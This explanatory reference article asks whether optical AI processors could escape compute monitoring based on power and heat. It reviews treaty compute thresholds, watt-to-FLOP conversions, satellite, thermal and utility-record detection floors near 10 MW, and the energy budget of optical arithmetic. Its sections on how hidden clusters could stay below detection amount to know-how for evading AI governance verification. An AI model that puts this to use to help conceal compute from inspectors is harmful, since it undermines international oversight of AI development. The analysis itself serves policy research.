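# Could Optical AI Processors Escape Compute Monitoring Based on Power and Heat?

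## Compute limits, electrical power and optical processors

Compute monitoring means checking how much computing capacity a company or state has for artificial intelligence (AI), where it is, and what it is used for. Several proposed international agreements on AI depend on it. Software is easy to copy and leaves little trace, so monitoring focuses on the chips that train and run large models, which are expensive, come from a few factories, and fill buildings that draw megawatts of power. Anyone breaking such an agreement would have to hide hardware, and one way to find it is to look for its electricity use and waste heat.

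Optical processors carry out part of the arithmetic of AI with light instead of transistors, and their makers advertise much lower power for the same work. If the makers are right, a cluster big enough to matter might draw no more power than an ordinary commercial building, which would make it harder to detect from its power use and heat. How much that would matter depends first on what the agreements would limit.

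### Limits on totals and limits on rates

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a rule applies, such as a ban or a duty to obtain a license or accept monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found two kinds of threshold. One counts the total floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary additions and multiplications, that go into a model. The other counts operations per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast a cluster can work and therefore roughly how big it is.

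Limits on total operations suit training, the process that sets a model's internal numbers, or weights. A training run has a beginning and an end, and runs with more operations have generally produced more capable models. The first threshold in force came with a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, and the European Union's AI Act followed in 2024, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22 FLOP.

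Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. A limit on training totals does not restrict it, because training is already over. Capping the total operations a cluster spends on inference would not help much either, because the cap would in effect limit how long the machines could stay on. A cluster running at 10^19 FLOP/s passes 10^24 operations in about 28 hours and 10^27 in about three years. A limit on operations per second does restrict such a cluster, because it applies to the hardware at every moment and for any workload.

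One proposal partly blurs this distinction. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any given output at 10^27 FLOP and the rate at 10^20 FLOP/s. An appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, counts training, data preparation and inference towards the total. It also counts the computation behind earlier AI outputs that the new one drew on, back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. An AI system that worked unattended for years could in principle reach the total cap. A service that answers separate questions would not, because each answer starts a new tally. For such steady work, the appendix takes the inference rate to be about the total speed of the cluster, so the rate cap is the effective limit.

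Inference should have its own limit because extra computing at run time now makes models more capable. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argued that this shift could derail governance based on training thresholds. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how a developer can keep the training run below the threshold and make up the difference with heavy inference. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small-scale example in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

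A hidden inference cluster could make up for some missing training compute, but only up to a point. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with ten times more compute reached with 111,300. That is a factor of 14, although the post gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. The returns diminish as models use more tokens, and past a certain number the scores stop rising. A hidden cluster could also run many copies of any model its owner already had.

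The table gives the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected in their appendix. Only four of the eight proposals include numerical thresholds: the draft treaty, Aguirre's essay, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025).

| Proposal | Total above which training is banned (FLOP) | Total above which a license or monitoring applies (FLOP) | Rate above which operation is banned (FLOP/s) | Rate above which a license or monitoring applies (FLOP/s) |
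|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none given | 16 H100 chips (about 1.6 × 10^16) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

The rate limits range from 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s, and the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is lower still. They differ partly because they serve different purposes. Aguirre wants to restrain the running of AI systems directly, as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set their rate limit mainly to protect the training limit, since a group with only 16 unmonitored H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. Their limit also covers clusters used only for inference, because it applies to any set of AI chips above the threshold. Having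 1,280 gigabytes of memory attached to the chips also triggers the limit.

### From operations per second to watts

Inspectors who can't enter a building to count its chips need a substitute measure, and electrical power consumption is an obvious one. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring power consumption. Aguirre's is not one of the five; it relies on the concentrated supply chain for chips and on security features built into the chips.

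Power can stand in for computing because every operation costs energy. A watt is one joule per second, so

operations per second = watts × operations per joule.

A meter or a thermal image gives an estimate of the watts a facility uses, but converting watts into computation requires knowing how many operations the hardware performs per joule. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes measuring the energy that reaches a site, converting it into an approximate number of operations, and judging from the result whether the facility is larger than the agreement allows. The paper adds that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and that the conversion needs more research.

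The conversion usually starts from the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. Including its share of a server's power, an H100 draws roughly 1 kilowatt, so it performs about 10^12 operations per joule. 10,000 H100-equivalents therefore perform about 10^19 FLOP/s and draw about 10 megawatts (MW). The next table, calculated for this reference, converts the proposed rate limits in the same way.

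| Rate (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Power at 1 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 16 kW |
| 10^17 | 100 | 100 kW |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 100 MW |

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, puts the leading data centers of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Aguirre's ceiling. Epoch AI estimated the 2026 capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 at 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Satellite images can't reliably distinguish data centers smaller than about 10 MW from other buildings, so most of the limits in the table correspond to facilities that are hard to identify by satellite even when they contain ordinary chips.

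The round figure of 1 kilowatt per H100 is low. The chip alone is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies that by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure, which gives 1.75 kilowatts. On that basis, a 10 MW site holds about 5,700 H100s rather than 10,000. An H100 facility is therefore easier for an inspector to notice than the 1-kilowatt figure suggests.

Newer chips have the opposite effect, because they do more computation per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. After four years of that trend, an inspector who still assumed H100s would underestimate the computing capacity of the newest facilities by a factor of four. Useful output per watt can grow much more. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing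 Performance per Watt* advertises up to 50 times more inference throughput per megawatt for its Blackwell generation than for the H100's generation, measured on the model DeepSeek-R1. This is a seller's best case, and it counts tokens rather than operations, so it includes gains from lower-precision number formats and better memory and links. Because the number of operations per joule changes, any monitoring scheme based on power has to keep revising the figure it uses.

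Number formats also make a compute limit harder to define. A chip that can process both 8-bit and 16-bit numbers performs 8-bit operations faster because they are easier. The draft treaty therefore multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. By that measure, a machine that performs 10^19 operations per second on 8-bit numbers counts as about 5,000 H100-equivalents rather than 10,000. Makers of unusual hardware often quote operations on short numbers, so their figures need this correction before comparison with a limit.

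Finally, the equation is better for setting an upper limit on a building's computation than for estimating it. Chips often run below full speed, and they draw considerable power while waiting for data. A building that draws 1 MW may not perform 10^18 FLOP/s, and it may not contain AI chips at all. But it cannot perform more than 1 MW times the operations per joule of the most efficient hardware its owner could have, so the limit is only as accurate as the estimate of that efficiency.

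### What an optical processor does with light

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which multiplies a list of input numbers by a grid of weights and adds up the products. The basic step is a multiply-accumulate (MAC), made up of one multiplication and one addition, which engineers usually count as two operations.

An optical (or photonic) processor performs this step with light. In one common arrangement, the brightness of a beam represents an input, and the transparency of an element in its path represents a weight. The brightness of the light that comes through is proportional to their product, and a detector that collects many beams at once adds the products. Optical processors are claimed to use little power because no transistor has to switch for each multiplication.

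Optical accelerators leave part of the computation to electronics. In *Scaling AI in the data centre power bottleneck*, Phillip Burr, head of product at the Oxford optical accelerator company Lumai, describes a system in which light performs the large matrix multiplications. Conventional silicon handles the control logic, the memory operations and the non-linear functions that a network applies between multiplications. Converters must turn digital numbers into analog signals on the way in and back again on the way out. In Burr's account, the optical unit connects to a server through a standard interface and works beside ordinary processors, while a compiler sends it the parts of a program that involve heavy matrix arithmetic.

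An "optical" cluster in this sense thus combines optical and electronic parts, and the low energy of the light applies to only part of its electricity use. Burr writes that the optical step needs "far less energy" than electronic switching. That may well be true, but it does not show how the cluster's total energy use would change. Patel and Singh (2026) reviewed the available types of AI hardware in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* and judged photonic computing promising but not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models.

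Optical links differ from optical processors, although companies market both as photonics. A link carries data between chips as light through a fiber or waveguide, but the chips still do their arithmetic with transistors. Links can cut the power a data center uses to move data between chips, but they don't change the energy used for arithmetic. A data center with optical fiber throughout may contain no optical processors.

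### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

The benefit of faster, more efficient matrix multiplication depends on the phase of inference. During prefill, a language model processes the whole prompt at once. The hardware loads each weight from memory and uses it for many tokens, so the work consists of large matrix multiplications and arithmetic speed determines how long it takes. During decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. For a single request, the hardware must reload the weights for every token and uses each weight only once per load, so the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for memory, as Patel and Singh describe.

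Decode also depends on the KV cache. As the model processes each token, it computes two sets of numbers, keys and values, that are used in processing later tokens. The machine stores them in the cache to avoid recomputing them, and reads the cache again for every new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. For LLaMA-3 70B, an open model from Meta whose weights take up 140 gigabytes, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at about 128,000. Each simultaneous request needs its own cache.

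Burr aims optical hardware at prefill, the phase with the heavy arithmetic, and calls decode largely memory-bound. That complicates measuring compute in H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues chose because they consider the speed of operations more important than a chip's other properties, such as its memory. The choice is reasonable for training, but in inference an optical machine could match 10,000 H100s in operations per second and still produce far fewer tokens if its memory could not keep up.

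Suppose an optical facility, including its electronics and cooling, did ten times as many operations per joule as one built from H100s. With 1 MW, it could reach 10^19 FLOP/s, the level at which Miotti and colleagues would ban operation. An inspector who measured the site's power use and assumed it ran H100s would estimate only 10^18 FLOP/s. If the factor were 1.5 instead of ten, the inspector's error would be smaller than the one that two years of ordinary chip progress already causes.

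An inspector can look up the best available number of operations per joule for ordinary AI chips, because a few companies make the chips and publish their specifications, and many customers measure them. For optical machines, the number may be higher, and so far it is based mostly on prototypes and the makers' own statements. Does this prevent an inspector from estimating computation from power use, or does it only make an already rough estimate somewhat rougher?

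## How power draw and heat reveal a data center

To estimate a data center's computing from its power draw, inspectors must first find the building and measure the power it uses. They can look for the building in electricity records, thermal satellite images, or ordinary satellite photographs that show cooling equipment. All three methods depend on the same energy, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat.

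### Electricity in, heat out

A chip that draws 700 watts gives off 700 watts of heat. The same holds for the memory, the power supplies and even the fans, since friction slows the air they push and warms it slightly. In an investigation for the Pulitzer Center, the journalism group Amenaza Roboto notes that a data center turns virtually all its electricity into heat, and that a cooling system only moves this heat outdoors. The exceptions are tiny, such as the few thousandths of a watt that light signals carry out of the building through each optical fiber.

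Optical processors follow the same rule. A laser turns part of its electricity into light and the rest directly into heat. The elements that represent the weights absorb some of the light, and the detectors absorb most of what remains. An object that absorbs light gets hotter because the energy passes into its atoms or molecules (NASA, 2026). A detector also converts some of the light into an electric current, which warms the circuits it flows through. An optical cluster that draws 1 MW therefore releases 1 MW of heat, as a GPU cluster drawing the same power would, and it can give off less heat only by using less electricity.

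A data center's heat can be measured outdoors. David Sailor and colleagues at Arizona State University drove cars fitted with temperature sensors around four data centers near Phoenix, ranging from 36 to 169 MW, as ASU News reported in *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). The sites' cooling equipment blew out air 8 to 14°C warmer than the air around it. Downwind air averaged 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than upwind air, and the researchers could detect the difference up to about 500 meters away. This method works for someone who already suspects a site and can drive up to it. The warming near a much smaller site could be lost among ordinary temperature differences between streets.

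### Electricity records

An electricity meter gives the most direct measurement of a data center's power draw. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an analyst would look in a utility's records for a high load that barely changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use far more power by day, while chips in a long training run draw it around the clock. Inference fits this pattern less well, because a service whose users live in one region is busier when they are awake.

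This method needs utilities to cooperate, and a government that was itself breaking an agreement would have little reason to order them to. Wasil and colleagues mention two other ways to get grid data, espionage and devices that measure activity on the grid. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. But those economists needed only a rough total for a whole country, which is a different task from finding a single customer among millions.

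How hard it is to identify a data center from its power use depends on how many other customers have similar loads. A 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Pilz and Heim thought this was probably too low because it left out some company-owned and Chinese sites. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers were above 100 kilowatts (kW). The number above 1 MW must lie between those two estimates. Inspectors with access could check a list of 1,325 buildings one by one. At 100 kW, they would also have to consider ordinary businesses with steady loads, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers.

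Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power records would reveal even fairly large clusters. They calculate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to reveal a secret data center. They also say that chips' performance per watt has been rising by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that pace, according to a calculation made for this reference, the computing that needs 6 MW today would need about 0.9 MW after four years, or 1.6 MW at the slower rate that Epoch AI measured. Improvements in ordinary chips are therefore already making clusters of a given computing capacity harder to detect from power records, even without optics.

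### Thermal images from satellites

Thermal satellites measure infrared radiation, from which analysts work out the temperature of roofs, pavement and soil. They can do this without the consent of the country being imaged. The best-known free images come from the US Landsat satellites. A poster from HAQAST (2025), a NASA applied-science program, includes a Landsat 8 image in which the QTS Atlanta 1 data center is visibly warmer than its surroundings. However, the analysts already knew the data center's location, and the warmth in a single image may come more from sunlight on a dark roof than from servers.

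Landsat's thermal images are also coarse and infrequent. According to HAQAST (2026), the Landsat 8 sensor has a resolution of 100 meters and passes over each place at about ten in the morning, once every 16 days, or every 8 days when combined with Landsat 9. A 10 MW data center can fit into roughly 2,000 square meters, which is a fifth of one pixel.

The difficulty for a satellite is how the heat leaves the building, not how much there is. Ten megawatts spread over one Landsat pixel comes to 1,000 watts per square meter, about as much as full midday sunshine (a calculation made for this reference). But most of the heat leaves in moving air or as water vapor, and the satellite measures surface temperature, so only the part that warms the roof and nearby ground affects the reading.

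*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) used satellite records and found that land surfaces warmed by 2°C on average after AI data centers began operating. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, reports that the estimates went as high as 9°C and notes that the analysis implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat. But independent researchers cited by Fortune (2026) say that much of the extra heat comes from putting any building where plants used to grow. The science writer Andy Masley also pointed out that the study's sensor has pixels 1 kilometer wide, too large to separate a data center from its neighborhood.

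Amenaza Roboto's study for the Pulitzer Center separated the warming caused by lost vegetation from the warming caused by servers and their cooling. It used 32,861 Landsat readings from 25 years to compare a data center site in Pando, Uruguay, before construction and in operation. The data center has a maximum capacity of 12 MW, and a nearby post office depot and textile warehouse served as controls. The site had become 2.1°C warmer relative to its surroundings, of which about 0.2°C was a background trend. Loss of vegetation explained 83% of the remaining 1.9°C, and the servers and their cooling explained 17%, or 0.32°C.

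The temperature fell steadily with distance from the two control buildings but stayed nearly level for the first 150 meters from the data center, which the journalists attribute to warm air from the cooling equipment. So a data center of about 10 MW leaves a thermal trace that is detectable in free satellite data. But the journalists knew the location and opening date, and they needed a quarter of a century of data to isolate a warming of a third of a degree. If the effect grows in proportion to capacity, a 1 MW site would add about 0.03°C. The Pando center never ran at full capacity during the study, so the effect per megawatt may be somewhat larger than this estimate.

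Commercial satellites now take much sharper thermal images. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), the British company SatVu advertises a resolution of 3.5 meters, at which a 2,000-square-meter building would fill about 160 pixels. SatVu says its images show which chillers and substations are working, and therefore whether a data center has started operating. The company is describing its own service, which is meant for investors who want to monitor sites they already know about.

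Searching for unknown sites would be much harder. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometers, so a single pass over the mainland United States would take around 500,000 scenes. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center might stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling never stop. Checking for that pattern would take repeated passes at different hours of the day and night. Landsat can't provide these, but DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu hopes to offer up to 20 visits a day with a future group of satellites. If that happens, thermal imaging could become considerably better than the published studies suggest.

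### Cooling equipment in satellite photographs

Ordinary satellite photographs show a data center's cooling equipment, though not the heat itself. Fans must move about 800 cubic meters of air per second to remove 10 MW of heat if the air warms by 10°C (calculated for this reference). Equipment of that size usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI considers the large chillers of big data centers hard to hide.

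Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top. The others are rows of backup generators along the building and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Analysts at Epoch AI then count the cooling units and estimate how much heat each can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. The model uses the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. Two formulas turn the result into power:

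power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = power of the computing equipment × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators.

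Epoch AI's example is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the cooling water flow listed in a permit document gives almost the same number. Since the cooling overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, the formulas give a total power of about 210 to 250 MW for the building.

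Other checks were less precise but still useful. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, though the analysts had adjusted the model partly to fit those reference cases. They estimate that 80% of their figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

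This method would work unchanged on an optical cluster, because it measures how much heat a building can remove, whatever produces the heat. Estimating the cluster's computing capacity from its power draw would be harder. Epoch AI usually infers which chips a company has installed from records of who bought what and when, then multiplies the number of chips by their published speed. For a building full of unfamiliar optical machines, an analyst would have neither the sales records nor a reliable speed.

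Cooling equipment is also better for measuring sites than for finding them. Epoch AI learns of most data centers from company announcements, news reports and existing databases, then uses images to confirm and measure them. Its analysts recognized a group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi, for example, only after a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in the area. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. By December 3, the estimate had reached 46%, although the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI says that many data centers below 100 MW are missing and could add up to a significant amount. Some large ones are also hard to identify, because a standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

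*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) report by a trained image analyst, is more doubtful about searching. It covers mainly data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding even these without prior information, since the buildings can look too generic. Smaller data centers may sit inside existing commercial buildings and show none of the usual features. The report also lists clouds and cost as obstacles. Images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so at the lowest price one pass over the mainland United States would cost roughly $120 million. A government could afford that, but it would then have to pick out the data centers from millions of other buildings.

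### From 10 MW down to 100 kW

Every method has a detection floor, the facility power below which it cannot distinguish data centers from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten place the floor for satellite photographs at about 10 MW. To explain why, they compared the cooling equipment of data centers of three sizes with that of ordinary American buildings.

| Facility power | H100-equivalents | Typical cooling equipment | Buildings with similar equipment | Other users with a steady load of this size |
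|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Arrays of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly very large buildings | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers: long boxes on the roof or on a pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
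| 100 kW | 100 | Two to six small air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Shops, offices and other ordinary commercial buildings | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operation |

A 10 MW data center would look odd, because it would have a row of cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW data center would use air-cooled chillers instead, which serve buildings with 19% of American commercial floor space. A 100 kW data center fits into a 12-meter container, and its air conditioning resembles the packaged units found on 43% of all commercial buildings.

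The contrast at 10 MW may be weaker than this comparison implies. In Epoch AI's Omaha example, 14 fans account for 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW each. One cooling tower with a fan of that size could serve a 10 MW site, so an analyst might have to spot a single tower instead of a long row. Large AI sites do not always use towers either. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has air-cooled chillers, the type that Koopmanschap and Barten associate with 1 MW. A 10 MW site cooled this way would need several times as many chillers as a hotel, which is still unusual but less distinctive.

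Most of the direct evidence for the 10 MW floor comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centers from satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. Only four facilities were below 10 MW, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and Clymer had labeled the smallest as a small university cluster.

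The four misses don't establish where detection stops working. The largest missed site had 3.2 MW and all the recognized ones had more than 10 MW, so the threshold could lie anywhere between the two. The misses also don't prove that small sites are undetectable, since a classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten list the reliance on a single open analysis among their limitations. They add that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that no published research reflects.

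The 10 MW floor may also be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten report the share of data centers that the classifier recognized, but not how often it mistook other buildings for data centers. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a hundred, a search of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false leads. An analyst already looking at the right building can therefore recognize a data center of roughly 10 MW or more, but researchers using public sources can probably find unknown data centers only at sizes closer to Epoch AI's 100 MW.

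The detection floor is a power level, so it is the same for optical and electronic machines. A 10 MW optical data center would need about as much cooling equipment as a 10 MW data center full of GPUs, and an analyst could not tell them apart in an overhead photograph.

### Large loads that are not AI

A site well above the floor may not be used for AI at all. The US Energy Information Administration, whose count Koopmanschap and Barten use, identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW. Like AI data centers, the mines contain racks of chips that run day and night and need strong cooling. The data center that SatVu uses as an example of its thermal imaging is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas.

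Smelters and chip factories also draw large, steady loads, although they usually look different from above. A smelter can also release less heat than the electricity it draws, because some of that energy is stored chemically in the metal. An inspector with meter readings and an accurate heat measurement could in principle detect the difference, but no published thermal method is close to accurate enough. Strong heat signals are common in industry, and SatVu plans to apply its images to steel and cement plants too.

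Even a confirmed data center may contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity in 2024 went to non-AI work, such as storage and ordinary cloud services. That share has probably fallen since, as companies have built huge AI sites. But images of the outside still can't show whether a smaller or older data center contains AI chips.

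For this reason, several authors treat remote detection as a way of choosing which buildings to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite and infrared images, especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images of nuclear facilities to check what governments declare and to plan its visits. A list of suspicious loads proves very little without such visits, and checking a false lead takes an inspector only a few days.

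### Early hopes and later estimates

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for remote detection, because chips give off a lot of heat that is hard to mask. They also expected machine learning to make satellite searches more effective, but thought coarse energy readings might catch only large violations.

Later that year, Scher and Thiergart were more skeptical. They expect that a government with the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, so they would rather trace chips from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as limits get stricter. Because deliberate concealment weakens every detection method, they can't rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

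Much of the disagreement is about facility size. Wasil and colleagues were writing about large facilities, and the evidence since 2024 supports them. The Phoenix measurements, Epoch AI's estimates and Clymer's classifier all indicate that large data centers are conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart were concerned with clusters of about 6 MW, and nothing published since shows that anyone can reliably find those. The Uruguayan study is the clearest test of infrared detection, and it found a real but faint signal at 12 MW.

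Koopmanschap and Barten still see value in combining methods. A data center that looks like an ordinary building may draw a suspicious amount of power, and one whose electricity bill is normal for its area may have conspicuous cooling. Because the two methods fail for different reasons, using both leaves fewer candidates than using either alone. This helps when one method misses a site that draws a lot of power, but it helps much less against hardware that needs less power. If an optical cluster did the same work with a tenth of the electricity, its metered load, the heat visible in thermal images and the cooling capacity it needs would all shrink by about the same factor.

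## Where the energy goes in an optical matrix multiplication

Multiplying with light uses almost no energy. Most of an optical processor's power goes to the electronics that carry numbers to the light and measure the result, and to the parts that hold the weights. The energy saved therefore depends on how many multiplications share the energy used for each of these tasks.

A picojoule (pJ) is 10^-12 joules, a femtojoule (fJ) is 10^-15, an attojoule (aJ) is 10^-18, and a zeptojoule (zJ) is 10^-21. An H100 with its share of a server performs 10^12 operations per joule, so it uses 1 pJ per operation, or 2 pJ per MAC.

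### From memory to light and back

To multiply an input by a weight that is already in place, an optical processor reads the input from memory, and a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns it into a voltage. The voltage drives a modulator, which sets the brightness of a light beam. The beam passes through the element that represents the weight, and a photodetector turns the remaining light into an electric current. An amplifier strengthens this weak signal, an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures it, and the processor writes the result back to memory.

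*Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma et al., 2023), a study of how language models would run on optical hardware, estimates the energy of each step based on existing components. The table converts the study's memory figures from energy per bit to energy per 8-bit number. The figure for light applies the study's assumptions to a model as wide as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

| Step | Energy |
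|---|---|
| Reading an 8-bit number from memory on the chip | 2.4 pJ |
| Reading an 8-bit number from memory outside the chip | 8 pJ |
| DAC, 5-bit number | 10 pJ |
| Modulator | 0.005 pJ |
| Light for one MAC | 0.000004 pJ |
| Amplifier | 2.4 pJ |
| ADC, 7-bit number | 3.2 pJ |
| Writing the result to memory on the chip | 2.4 pJ |

If a single multiplication went through all these steps alone, using memory on the chip, it would use about 20 pJ, ten times as much as on an H100. Optics can still use less energy overall because light is easy to copy and add. Lenses or splitters can send one input to thousands of weights at once, so the processor converts it only once. One detector can also add thousands of products before the ADC measures the sum.

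Converters use more energy as precision rises. In the power model of *SKYLIGHT* (2026), a design for an optical processor, a converter's power is proportional to its sampling rate times 2^b/(b + 1), where b is the number of bits. Going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies the power by about nine. The energy figures for ADCs vary widely between papers. *Green Light* (2026), a study of small optical accelerators, lists an ADC that uses 2.55 milliwatts (mW) at a billion samples per second, or about 2.6 pJ per sample. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) assumes 100 mW for a 10-bit ADC at the same sampling rate, or 100 pJ per sample.

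Designers of optical processors therefore prefer numbers with few bits, and neural networks work well with these up to a point. When Anderson and colleagues simulated a small language model, it performed about as well with 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs as with numbers that had many more bits, but its errors rose sharply with 5-bit outputs.

### The energy formula

A matrix multiplication involves many inputs and many weights, and their numbers determine how far the processor can spread the cost of loading and converting them. Take a matrix of inputs with n rows and d columns, and a matrix of weights with d rows and k columns. In a language model, each row of inputs represents one token, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent a token), and k is the number of outputs per token. Anderson and colleagues give the total energy as

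E = (nd + dk)E_load + nkE_det + ndkE_optical.

Here E_load is the energy needed to load one number, which includes reading it from memory, converting it and modulating the light. E_det is the energy needed to detect one output, which includes amplifying it, converting it and writing it to memory. E_optical is the energy of the light for one MAC. The processor loads nd inputs and dk weights, detects nk outputs, and performs ndk MACs. Dividing the formula by ndk gives the energy per MAC:

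E_load/k + E_load/n + E_det/d + E_optical.

The first term is the energy used for the inputs, which is shared across k outputs. The second is the energy used for the weights, which is shared across n tokens. The third is the energy used for the outputs, each of which is the sum of d products. An electronic chip uses energy for the arithmetic of every MAC separately, so its energy per MAC stays roughly constant regardless of matrix size.

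In GPT-3, d is 12,288. If k is also 12,288, the matrix holds 151 million weights. A processor that streams them in for a single token (n = 1) performs 151 million MACs, one per weight loaded. At n = 1,000, it loads the same weights once and performs 151 billion MACs, or 1,000 per weight loaded.

The next table, calculated for this reference, applies the component energies above. It uses 18 pJ for loading a weight from off-chip memory, 12.4 pJ for loading an input from on-chip memory, and 8 pJ for detecting an output. For comparison, the last row describes an electronic chip that reads weights from the same off-chip memory and uses 300 fJ per MAC for arithmetic, the figure that Anderson and colleagues use for Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100.

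| Energy per MAC | n = 1 | n = 1,000 | Weights already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading weights | 18,000 fJ | 18 fJ | 0 |
| Loading inputs | 1 fJ | 1 fJ | 1 fJ |
| Detecting outputs | 0.65 fJ | 0.65 fJ | 0.65 fJ |
| Light | 0.004 fJ | 0.004 fJ | 0.004 fJ |
| Optical total | about 18,000 fJ | about 20 fJ | about 1.7 fJ |
| Electronic chip | about 8,300 fJ | about 308 fJ | 300 fJ |

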